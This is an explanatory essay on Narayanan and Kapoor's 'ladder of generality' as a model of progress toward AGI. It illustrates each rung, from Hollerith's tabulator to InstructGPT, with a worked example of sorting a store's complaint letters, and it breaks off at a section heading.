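# The ladder of generality as a model of progress toward artificial general intelligence

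## What is the ladder of generality, and what is it meant to show?

The ladder of generality is a model of the history of computing as a series of rungs. Each rung is a way of computing that lets people put a machine to a new task with less work than the rung below required. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the model in *AI Snake Oil* (Princeton University Press, September 2024). They drew from it the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's work as well as people can, is a serious long-term possibility. Nobody can say how many rungs lie between present systems and AGI, though, and they judge that we are not yet high on the ladder.

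Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate when the book came out. "Snake oil" is an American idiom for a fraudulent remedy, and the book mainly criticizes programs that supposedly predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will fail to show up for trial or a student will drop out of college. Narayanan and Kapoor think much better of generative AI, which produces text and images. Timothy B. Lee quotes the book at length in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* and places the pair between people who doubt that generative AI will ever be useful and people who would welcome machines that supersede humanity. The ladder belongs to the book's more hopeful half. It is an argument about how far AI has come and how much anyone can know about what progress remains, and a reader can accept it and still find today's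 chatbots remarkable.

The ladder appears in the fifth chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", where an existential threat means a danger to the survival of humanity. AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* describes the chapter as exposing "shortcomings and fallacies" in popular discussion of that threat. The chapter begins with what experts think, followed by two sections on the ladder, one on its history and one on what might come next. Later sections cover whether AI could speed up its own development, whether it could go rogue, and whether a global ban on powerful AI makes sense.

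Narayanan and Kapoor use the ladder of generality, a history of computing near the front of their chapter about human extinction, to question whether there is a line that a laboratory crosses when it builds AGI. Much of the worry about OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, two leading AI companies founded to build AGI, rests on the idea that there is one. On this view, a laboratory that crossed the line could run thousands of copies of an AI as able as a human AI researcher and have them build still stronger AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a widely read essay of June 2024 that the leading laboratories would create AGI before the end of the decade and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

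### What the authors mean by AGI

In the book, AGI means AI that can perform most or all economically relevant tasks as effectively as any human. The definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open whether such a system would be conscious, how it would work internally, and whether it would have its own aims. Read literally, it also includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, so it is harder to meet than a definition limited to work at a computer.

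Three months before the book appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan used a stricter wording in their newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*. Their post *AI scaling myths* describes a level of generality at which AI can do "any economically valuable job" as effectively as any human, and calls this one definition of AGI among others. A system that handled most tasks but failed at a few could meet the book's definition and still miss this one. The difference matters for forecasts because the last few jobs may well be the hardest. In the same post, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accuse the heads of AI companies of predicting AGI within three years and then, instead of admitting the mistake, diluting the term until it meant very little.

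### The seven levels

The book's ladder has a floor and six rungs:

- Floor: special-purpose hardware, meaning a machine for a single task, such as tabulating a census.
- Rung 1: programmable computers, which people can set up for different tasks.
- Rung 2: stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in memory, so that a new task needs new software and no rewiring.
- Rung 3: machine learning, which gets a program's behaviour from examples instead of rules that someone writes by hand.
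- Rung 4: deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks that find useful features in raw data themselves.
- Rung 5: pretrained models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.
- Rung 6: instruction-tuned models, which have had further training so that they carry out requests in ordinary language.

The authors describe each rung as "more flexible, and more general, than the previous one". They measure generality by the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. That effort has fallen over time, and "we can view this as increasing generality", they write. A new method therefore counts as a rung if it reduces the work needed for each new task. Beating a human champion at a single game would not be enough if the next game took just as much labour to program.

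Lee quotes two passages that apply the measure. With a general-purpose computer, people no longer had to build a device for every task, but they still had to write software. Machine learning removed the need to write software, but people still had to assemble a dataset and fit a learning algorithm to it. Lee extends the account to language models like GPT-4, whose users gather no data and describe what they want in plain English. His version has fewer stages than the book's list because it treats programmable and stored-program computers as one advance and omits deep learning. The book's argument does not depend on the exact number of stages, but the difference is a reason not to treat the rungs as units of equal size.

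Instruction-tuned language models are at the top of the list because the post dates from 2024, when chatbots were, by its measure, the most general thing computing had to offer. The post calls these models "the latest step in the ladder".

### The argument in five claims

What the authors conclude from this history comes apart into five claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. **Generality comes in degrees.** "We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general,'" they write in the chapter, and they find in the history of AI "a gradual increase in generality" instead. In the post they call generality a spectrum.
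2. **Generality has risen in steps.** The post describes the history as a punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long quiet stretches that short bursts of change interrupt. The authors add that the word "ladder" should not suggest linear progress.
3. **Nobody knows which current innovation will be the next step.** Researchers are producing thousands of innovations, and any of them might turn out to be the next rung, or none might.
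4. **Nobody knows how many steps remain.** The number between here and AGI is unknown, and the present path may be a dead end that never gets there.
5. **We are not very high up.** The authors consider AGI a "serious long-term possibility" but write that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet".

The statements about degrees and steps concern the past, so historians of computing can check whether the work of setting a machine to a new task fell with each rung, and whether it fell in bursts. The answers do not depend on future progress. The descriptions "gradual" and "punctuated" are in some tension, since the first suggests a slope and the second a staircase. They are compatible if "gradual" means only that generality never went from nothing to everything in a single move. That reading allows for large, sudden jumps, including a future one.

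Narayanan and Kapoor support their two claims of ignorance about the future with an observation about the past. At every step of the ladder, they write in the post, AI researchers have been "terrible" at predicting how far the current approach would go, what would replace it and when, what new uses the replacement would have, and what it would mean for safety. They expect this to continue. That is an extrapolation from a trend, and in the same post they criticize Aschenbrenner's timeline as "fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation". Aschenbrenner extends a curve to reach a date, while Narayanan and Kapoor extend a record of failed forecasts to argue that nobody should trust dates. Their use of the past is more modest, but they too assume that the future will resemble it, and their argument would be much weaker if researchers became better at forecasting their own field.

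The judgement that we are not very high up is the hardest to interpret, because height on a ladder can be measured from the bottom or against the top. The history can establish that we are six rungs up from the bottom. But our distance from the top is what matters for AGI, and it depends on how many rungs remain. The authors have just said that nobody knows that number, so it could be one. A commenter under Lee's article made the same objection, that we cannot rule out being about one breakthrough away from highly capable AI.

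The claim that we are still low on the ladder therefore needs support from outside the ladder, and the chapter offers some. It argues that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can write it down in full, and that beyond a certain point AI will improve only through long periods of learning from real interactions with people. Its example is the self-driving car. Early progress looked rapid but then proved far slower than experts had expected, because they had underestimated how hard it is to collect data from real roads and learn from it. The chapter adds that AGI would have to navigate the social world as well as the physical one. This is a reason to think AGI is still a long way off, and whether it is right does not depend on whether the history of AI fits the ladder.

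The last three claims could also become outdated. "Nobody knows which innovation is next" would be false once a new rung is plainly in use, and "not very high up *yet*" implies that the position may change. The claims described here date from 2024, although the paperback of September 2025 has a new preface and epilogue.

Lee explains most directly how the ladder bears on existential risk. If generality rises by degrees, there is no reason to expect a break when a laboratory "achieves AGI", and by then AI development may already be so automated that AGI has little left to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor later devoted an essay to this point, *AGI is not a milestone*. The ladder alone does not show that advanced AI would be safe, however, because a system could become dangerous by degrees. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other arguments, including that defenders will have AI too and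 that societies can guard against particular dangers, for instance by regulating the laboratory supplies needed to make a virus. In a separate passage, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split "intelligence" into capability and power, and use that distinction to deny that very capable AI would make human labour superfluous.

### The ladder in the 2025 essay

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the ladder in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a transformative technology that can be controlled by ordinary means, and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. The essay replaces the book's single history with three processes that run at different speeds: AI methods advance, developers turn methods into applications, and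 people and organisations adopt the applications.

The ladder describes only the first of these. "We conceptualize progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality," the authors write. The measure is still human effort per new task. One of the essay's examples that fits this measure well is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. It can become better at chess than any human when its developers give it "little more than a description of the game" and enough computing power. Programmers of earlier chess machines had to work out a great deal about chess themselves.

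The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book and the essay for Jotwell in June 2026, reads the passage differently. He divides the rise of a technology into invention, innovation (making an invention into a useful tool) and diffusion (the spread of the technology through society). He writes that innovation and diffusion need slow, messy work by whole societies, which nobody can speed up by buying more chips, and he takes the climb up the ladder as a metaphor for that work.

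The essay's wording counts against Ohm's reading. Ohm classes progress in methods as invention, and his example of an invention is the next version of a large language model. A new rung would therefore be an invention, the one category he leaves out of the metaphor. The authors' guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, also counts against his reading. In it, they say they expect slow timelines because AI's effects will be slow and gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They could not have written this if they thought of the ladder as the slow part.

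Ohm's reading has some basis, because the stages affect one another. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes a loop in which later stages depend on earlier ones, while the earlier ones can advance only with lessons from later use. AlphaZero avoided this loop by training only against itself, and it surpassed every human chess player in history after three hours. Work on the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, began some twenty years ago, and each stage of their development required painstaking trials on the road. Where methods can improve only through this kind of use, slow adoption will also slow progress up the ladder.

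That is an extra premise, though, and it may hold for driving but not for mathematics, where a program can check its own work. Without that premise, the height of the ladder and the speed of diffusion are separate questions. Several new rungs in quick succession would not refute the forecast of slow economic change, and figures on how few firms use AI every day are not evidence that the next rung is far off.

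## What work did each rung remove?

Anyone can check the ladder's claims about the past by taking a single job and asking what a person had to do at each level before a machine could do it. Suppose a department store has to send each letter of complaint to billing, deliveries or repairs. At the lower levels this is a thought experiment, because nobody ever gave this job to a census tabulator. But the people who built and ran the early machines recorded their work well enough to show fairly exactly what the store would have had to do.

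### The floor: Hollerith's tabulator

Clerks compiled the 1880 United States census by making tally marks in small squares and adding them up. In *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), the engineer Herman Hollerith estimated that a paper strip with one line per person would be more than 500 miles long for the 1890 census. Clerks would have to go through it repeatedly to count every combination of facts they wanted. He proposed using a punched card for each person instead. An operator placed the card in a press and pulled down a handle. Wherever there was a hole, a pin passed through into a cup of mercury and closed an electric circuit. The circuit either advanced a counter by one or opened the lid of a compartment in a sorting box, and the operator dropped the card in by hand.

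The government held a contest in 1888 to choose a method, and three inventors processed returns from St. Louis. Hollerith sorted the data into categories in 5.5 hours, while his rivals took 44.5 and 55.5, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. But he had first spent 72.5 hours putting the data on cards, about 93% of his total time. The tabulator removed nearly all the work of counting but added the work of punching cards. For the 1890 census, clerks punched 60 million cards, most of them one hole at a time. An average operator then put about 7,000 cards a day through the machine, at least ten times as many as a clerk could process without it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census*.

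This machine was somewhat more flexible than "special-purpose" suggests. An operator could change what it counted by moving the wires that joined the press to the counters. Relays made it possible to combine facts, so that a counter registered only bakers from Tennessee, for example, as described in WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024). The Army was already using Hollerith's cards for its health statistics, and he had just designed another card for deaths in New York City. But the machine could only count and sort, so a new kind of operation required a new machine. To add up amounts for farm statistics and railroad accounts, Hollerith had to build one with adding units inside, which Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith Integrating Tabulator* dates to 1896.

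With a tabulator, the store would have to employ a clerk to read every letter and punch a card for it. If the clerk punched only the department, the machine would just sort the cards into piles. It could do slightly more if the clerk punched the facts of the complaint and an operator wired the relays so that "furniture" and "broken" together opened the lid for repairs. The clerk would still do all the reading. To total the value of the refunds, the store would need one of the machines of 1896.

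### Rung 1: ENIAC

ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945, removed the need to build a new machine for each kind of calculation. It was a roomful of electronic adders, multipliers and other units. For each new calculation, programmers connected the units with cables and set their switches. *Programming the ENIAC* (Shustek, 2016) explains that to multiply after adding, they ran a wire between the adder and the multiplier.

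The mathematician Franz Alt, whose recollections appear in da Cruz (2011), *Programming the ENIAC*, remembered that every problem needed about 40 plugboards, each several feet in size, and thousands of wires. Plugging in the wires took several days and checking them took many more, so the operators usually changed problems only once every few weeks. Somebody also had to work out the wiring beforehand. The first programmers, six women the Army had recruited for their mathematics, had no manual because the engineers had no time to write one, so they taught themselves from the machine's block diagrams.

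W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on ENIAC, compared each set-up to designing "a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC component parts" (quoted in Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014, *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*). On that description, rung 1 still required a new machine for each problem, as the floor did, but the parts already existed. A few days of plugging therefore replaced the design and manufacture of a machine. However, the programmers had to fit each problem to the parts they had. The multiplier had 24 controls, each of which handled one multiplication in the program, and the unit that managed loops and branches had only ten electronic switches, called steppers.

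ENIAC worked on decimal numbers and had electronic memory for 200 digits, so the store's clerks would still have to read the letters and give each one a code, say 100 to 199 for payment. The programmers would wire up a test for each department, and ENIAC would punch the result on a card. Each test would tie up a stepper, so a store with a dozen departments would run out of steppers. But the same machine could total the refunds the following week.

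### Rung 2: the Manchester Baby

Tom Kilburn and Freddie Williams built the Baby at the University of Manchester to test a new kind of memory, which stored each binary digit as a spot of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. They kept the program in this memory along with the numbers it worked on. According to the University of Manchester's *The Baby*, they could then run a different program by resetting part of the memory from a small keyboard, without changing the circuits.

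The first program ran successfully on 21 June 1948. It had 17 lines and looked for the highest proper factor of a number. Within days Kilburn and Williams had tried it on 2¹⁸, for which they already knew the answer, and the machine got it right after 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions. Entering a program was slow even without cables, and Williams later said that theirs had been "laboriously inserted".

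Whether the Baby was the first computer to run a stored program depends on what "stored" means. ENIAC had run coded instructions two months earlier, on 12 April 1948. A group around the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to wire it permanently to carry out a fixed list of basic operations, which programmers selected by setting two-digit codes on banks of ten-position switches. The machine could read those switches but not change them. The engineering association IEEE therefore describes the Baby on its plaque as the first computer to run a program from "addressable read-write electronic memory", according to the citation reproduced in ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*. The order hardly matters for the ladder, since both machines replaced rewiring with code in the same spring.

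ENIAC's conversion is better evidence than the Baby of what the rung was worth, because the hardware stayed almost the same while the method of setting it up changed. Haigh and colleagues report that the conversion slowed an addition from 200 microseconds to 1,200, yet ENIAC's users wrote every later application in the new style. The first big one, a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was more than 800 instructions long. The new style did more than save users time, because the old set-up had a fixed number of controls for each operation, which limited how complicated a program could be. Still, the users evidently thought their own labour was scarcer than machine time.

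The Baby itself could not have sorted the store's letters. Its memory held 1,024 binary digits, enough for about 200 characters at five digits each, with no room left for a program. Larger machines soon followed. The Manchester group's design led to a commercial computer in February 1951, and in the same year the Census Bureau installed a UNIVAC I and began to retire its tabulators.

A computer with enough memory could, for the first time, take over some of the store's reading. A typist would enter each letter, and a program would sort it by keyword, sending "refund" or "overcharged" to billing, "late" to deliveries and "broken" to repairs. Someone now had to write those rules, and that work never ended. A customer might write "I want my money back", which contains none of the keywords. Another might complain about paying for a sofa that never came, which might match the rules for two departments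 or for none. The programmer had to foresee such letters or add a rule after they were misrouted.

Much of the labour on this rung disappeared before anyone reached the next one. The first programmers wrote binary code, and later ones wrote in languages such as Fortran and COBOL, which a compiler translated into binary. According to Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, compilers took over much of the tedious work. The ladder does not include compilers as a separate rung, although they arguably qualify by its own measure.

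### Rung 3: Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early form of machine learning, in 1957 and published it the next year. In its simplest form it takes a list of inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ, each of which is 1 if some feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each input has a weight w. The perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are present and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and otherwise 0:

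y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, otherwise y = 0

Training consists of showing it examples and changing the weights after each mistake. If t is the right answer and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, the rule for every weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

When the output is correct, t − y is zero and no weights change. If the perceptron outputs 0 when the correct output is 1, the weights of all the features present go up, and if it outputs 1 when the correct output is 0, they go down. The weights of absent features don't change, because xᵢ is zero.

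Suppose a perceptron sorts letters by three features, the words "refund", "late" and "broken", and an output of 1 means that a letter belongs to billing. All weights start at 0, the threshold is 0, and η is 1. The first letter contains "refund" and "late", and a clerk has marked it for billing. The total is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 0, and the weights of "refund" and "late" both rise to 1. The second letter contains only "late" and belongs to deliveries. The total is now 1, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1, and the weight of "late" falls back to 0. After these two corrections, only "refund" counts toward billing, and the perceptron classifies both letters correctly without anyone having written a rule. The store would use one such unit for each of its three departments.

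Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) uses a slightly different rule, in which units that are active during training simply gain in value. In the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (1960), written for the machine that Rosenblatt's laboratory built, Hay, Lynch and Smith recommend making corrections only after errors, because this generally leads to better learning. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) gives a convergence theorem for such procedures: if some set of weights gets every example right, the corrections will reach such a set in a finite number of steps.

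The Mark I could tell simple shapes apart. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 "association units" and eight response units, and it stored each weight as the position of a small dial turned by an electric motor. According to the operators' manual, a person had to guide the training. For each picture, the operator watched which responses were wrong, flipped a switch for each of them to send a correcting voltage back to the motors, checked every few seconds whether the answer had changed, and then flipped the switch back. Before a new experiment, the operator had to erase the old weights, which took at least twenty minutes, and perhaps rewire a plugboard as well. *Perceptron Redux*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, also describes the Mark I as highly dependent on human interaction. The *New York Times* headline about the invention in July 1958, recalled in Smithsonian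 magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The Mark I's hardware was closer to ENIAC than to the Baby. Only the method belongs on rung 3, and Rosenblatt's group also ran perceptrons as programs on ordinary digital computers.

Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that he was not mainly trying to invent devices for artificial intelligence, so he would not have seen his work as a rung on this ladder. Later engineers took from him the division of labour in which a person supplies answers and a procedure finds the weights.

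Under that division, people still had to label examples, though a store with an archive of old complaints would already have labels, because clerks had once sent those letters to the right place. People also had to choose the features, and the perceptron could not compute some combinations of them with any weights. Suppose the store wants to pick out letters that mention a refund or an exchange but not both. A letter with neither word must give 0, so θ cannot be negative. A letter with either word alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Then w₁ + w₂ exceeds θ too, and a letter with both words gives 1 when it should give 0. The computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of such limits in 1969, as Shadbolt (2022) recounts in *From So Simple a Beginning*.

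An engineer can solve this by adding a third feature, "mentions both", with a large negative weight. For decades, much of the work in machine learning was designing features like this by hand. For letters, people chose word counts, pairs of words, or the presence of an invoice number. For photographs, they devised elaborate measurements of edges and textures. The Mark I was an exception, because its association units were connected to the light sensors more or less at random and training never altered those connections. If the store next wanted its letters sorted by urgency, it would need new labels and probably new features, since the words that identify a department are little help in judging how urgent a letter is.

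### Rung 4: AlexNet

Deep learning removed most of the work of designing features. Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and then tested them on photographs the programs had not seen. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed.

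AlexNet took in the raw colour values of the pixels. Eight layers of adjustable weights, some 60 million weights in all, turned them step by step into a verdict. In a trained network of this type the first layer responds to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these. Nobody programs the combinations. They come from the same procedure that adjusts the final verdict, which is backpropagation. It starts from a number L that measures how wrong the output was, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L:

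w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The perceptron rule and backpropagation both adjust weights to reduce error. The perceptron rule applies only to the last layer, where the right answer is known. Backpropagation also adjusts the layers between the input and the last layer, for which no person could supply the right answers.

The method was old by 2012. Rosenblatt's book of 1962 has a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures", and Shadbolt says the modern form of backpropagation became influential in the mid-1980s. But the supply of labelled pictures and computing power had grown since then. Krizhevsky trained each network for five or six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. Labelling the pictures had taken far more work, and ImageNet's organizers had paid many thousands of people to do it through an online marketplace.

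The store could give a deep network the words of each letter in order, and the network would learn that "I want my money back" belongs with "refund" if the examples contained enough such phrases. No one would have to list features, and the network would have less trouble with the letter about the sofa that never came. But it would need many more labelled letters than a perceptron with three well-chosen words, perhaps tens of thousands, and a small store would not have them. To sort by urgency, the store would have to relabel the letters and train the network again.

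The 15.3% error rate was also partly due to the method of the next rung. It came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which Krizhevsky and his colleagues had first trained on a larger collection of photographs and then adapted to the contest. Averaging the other five gave an error rate of 16.4%.

### Rung 5: GPT-3

GPT-3, a pretrained model that Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in May 2020, learned to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusted its 175 billion weights to make this sum as small as possible over a vast amount of text:

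L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The right answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI filtered the main web collection from 45 terabytes down to about 570 gigabytes, so the 45 terabytes that Shadbolt gives for the training data is the size before filtering.

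A program that predicts text can also sort complaints. Suppose the store types in a letter followed by the word "billing", a second letter followed by "repairs", a third followed by "deliveries", and finally a new letter with nothing after it. The most likely continuation is the name of a department, and quite often it will be the right one. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. They usually gave the model between ten and a hundred examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. The examples are part of the input and don't change the model's weights, so they have no further effect once the store clears the prompt.

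Earlier pretrained models had already reduced the number of labelled examples a task needed. With BERT, which Google released in 2018, a developer trained the finished model a little further on the task, typically with some thousands of examples. GPT-3 made that further training optional. A manager with a dozen old letters could set up the sorting in an afternoon and add sorting by urgency the same day.

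The cost now came at the beginning. Shadbolt writes that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to produce, which only a few organizations could afford, though they had to pay only once and not for each task. Users had stopped designing features and were now adjusting prompts instead. Tony Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that the choice of examples in a prompt, and even their order, could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results then known.

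They had to fiddle because GPT-3 continued text and did not generally follow instructions. If the store typed in a letter and asked which department should handle it, the model might name one. It might equally well add another question, as though the first had come from a questionnaire, or continue the customer's complaint.

### Rung 6: InstructGPT

Early in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training in doing what people ask. About 40 contractors supplied the human part. They first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these demonstrations, on about 13,000 prompts. Then the model produced several answers to a request, between four and nine, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a second model, the reward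 model, which gives each answer a score r. They fitted the scores so that

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are then equally likely to win, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers earned high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from how it had written before. The reward model scored these answers in place of the contractors, because this stage required more answers than they could have judged.

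In the result that attracted the most notice, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion and is about 135 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. This last comparison is the most relevant to the ladder because it compares rung 6 with rung 5 at its best.

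These results measure preference, not accuracy, and the requests came largely from OpenAI's own customers, who wanted instructions followed. The small model did not know more than the large one. A few tens of thousands of prompts could hardly have taught it much about the world compared with the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's original training. The additional training made it easier for people to get at what the model had already learned. By the book's measure that is an increase in generality, though someone who takes the word to mean a wider range of abilities might disagree.

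The store can now write an instruction such as "Sort each letter into billing, deliveries or repairs, and answer with only the department's name." To sort by urgency, it writes another instruction. Nobody has to find examples, and the writer doesn't need to know how to program.

But a sentence carries less information than a thousand labelled letters. The archive showed what the store does about a sofa that the customer has paid for and never received. The sentence doesn't, so the model will answer according to whatever is usual in the text it learned from. The manager can add a second sentence for sofas and a third for gift vouchers, but is then writing rules again, though in English. Rung 5 removed the need for labelled examples in training, but the store still needs them for testing. To find out how often the model is wrong, the store has to have a clerk mark the right department on a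 few hundred letters, then compare those labels with the model's answers.

### Where the work went

The history bears out the ladder's basic claim. Setting up a machine for a new task required building a device at the bottom rung and requires a sentence at the top, and each step removed work that can be named. Some of that work is still done, but once for all users instead of once for each task. The people who converted ENIAC wired up a fixed list of operations so that later users would not have to touch the cables. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers so that later users would not have to supply examples. The user's effort falls at every rung, but the maker's may rise, and by the time of GPT-3 the shared work cost millions.

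The lower rungs also remain in use. InstructGPT is a pretrained deep network that runs as a program on stored-program computers, as do the systems on every rung above the second. A written program is still the sensible choice for a payroll, where the rules are known and must be applied exactly. A firm that asked a language model to work out wages from a sentence would risk errors with no benefit.

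The dates suggest that generality rose in bursts, but the gaps between them depend on which system stands for each rung. Fifty-five years separate the census of 1890 from ENIAC, and another 55 separate the first description of the perceptron from AlexNet. ENIAC and the Baby are only three years apart, and GPT-3 and InstructGPT less than two. Machine learning looks early because it is dated from Rosenblatt's perceptron, decades before most organizations had any use for it. Deep learning looks late because it is dated from its first great success, although its main procedure had been in circulation since the 1980s. Dating every rung from its first working idea would make the gaps more even, and dating them all from common use would change the gaps again.

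| Level | System | What a new task needs | What the store does about its letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: special-purpose hardware | Hollerith's tabulator, 1890 | A new machine | Clerks read every letter and punch a card; the machine sorts the cards |
| Rung 1: programmable computers | ENIAC, 1945 | Rewiring | Clerks read and code every letter; programmers spend days on cables and switches |
| Rung 2: stored-program computers | Manchester Baby, 1948 | A program | A programmer writes rules about words and keeps adding to them |
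| Rung 3: machine learning | Perceptron, 1957 | Labelled examples with hand-made features | Clerks label old letters; an engineer chooses which words to look for |
| Rung 4: deep learning | AlexNet, 2012 | Labelled examples alone | Clerks label perhaps tens of thousands of letters |
| Rung 5: pretrained models | GPT-3, 2020 | A few examples | A manager pastes a dozen sorted letters into the prompt |
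| Rung 6: instruction-tuned models | InstructGPT, 2022 | A sentence | A manager writes down what is wanted and checks a sample of the results |

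## What does "more general" mean, and is there only one ladder?

A stored-program computer, the kind that first ran a program at Manchester in 1948, can in principle do everything InstructGPT can do, because InstructGPT is a program and such a computer can run any program if it has enough memory. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor put InstructGPT four rungs above the stored-program computer on the ladder of generality.

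The principle comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. With one table it might add numbers, and with another it might sort names. Turing showed that a single machine, U, can do the work of all the others. Somebody writes the table of another machine, T, on U's tape, followed by T's input x, and U works out what T would have done:

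U(T's table, x) = T(x)

Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A real computer falls short of this only because its memory is limited. GPT-3's calculations are mostly multiplications and additions, which any stored-program computer can carry out, though at very different speeds. GPT-3 needs some 350 billion operations to produce one token. Even with enough memory and only one instruction per operation, the Baby at its 1948 speed would have taken more than sixteen years to produce the same token as a modern computer.

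If generality meant the range of functions a machine can compute, the climb would therefore have ended on rung 2. GPT-3 might even rank below the computer it runs on, which can compute any function that someone can write a program for. With its weights fixed and its input limited in length, GPT-3 computes only one function, with a huge but finite number of possible inputs.

Above rung 2, people have to know and do less. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the researcher Richard Friedberg, who wrote in 1958 that there are two ways to get a machine to translate languages or direct an organization. People can reduce the activity to a science so exact that they can tell a machine precisely how to do it, or they can develop a machine that can manage without such precise instructions. A computer could always run the program that sorts the department store's letters correctly,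 and the higher rungs are ways of finding that program with less human labour.

But a ranking by human effort depends on how good the result has to be. One sentence was enough to make InstructGPT play chess, though badly, while programmers spent years on a chess engine that beat the world champion. No amount of prompting would have made InstructGPT play that well, so its one-sentence instruction counts as the effort required only if bad play is acceptable. Effort orders the rungs, but performance determines where the top is, because the book's definition of AGI requires AI to perform tasks as effectively as any human. If quality didn't matter, the climb would have been nearly over by 2022, since an instruction can hardly get much shorter than a sentence.

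### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that has no place for human effort at all. According to Chollet, they summarized some 70 definitions from the literature in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

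Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ, such as a maze or a game of chess, responds to each action with a new observation and perhaps a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

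Nobody can calculate this number, because no program can compute K. If one could, a programmer could build it into a short search program that goes through all environments in order and stops at the first whose K exceeds a million bits. By definition, no program shorter than a million bits can produce that environment, but the search program, which is only a few thousand bits long, has just produced it. This is a contradiction, so no such program can exist. The other term, V, is the agent's expected reward over an unlimited future, and it would have to be calculated for infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter knew that their definition was not yet a test. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote their remark that "various practical challenges" remained.

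The formula is also of little use for the lower rungs. It rates agents, and a computer without a program is not an agent, so the stored-program computer has no score of its own. The formula also gives little weight to the tasks covered by the book's definition of AGI. A faithful simulation of the store's mailroom, with its sofas, vans and annoyed customers, would need a very long program, so succeeding in it would add almost nothing to the sum. An agent that could do every paid job might score lower than one that excelled at a great many tiny abstract games.

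### What a skill cost to acquire

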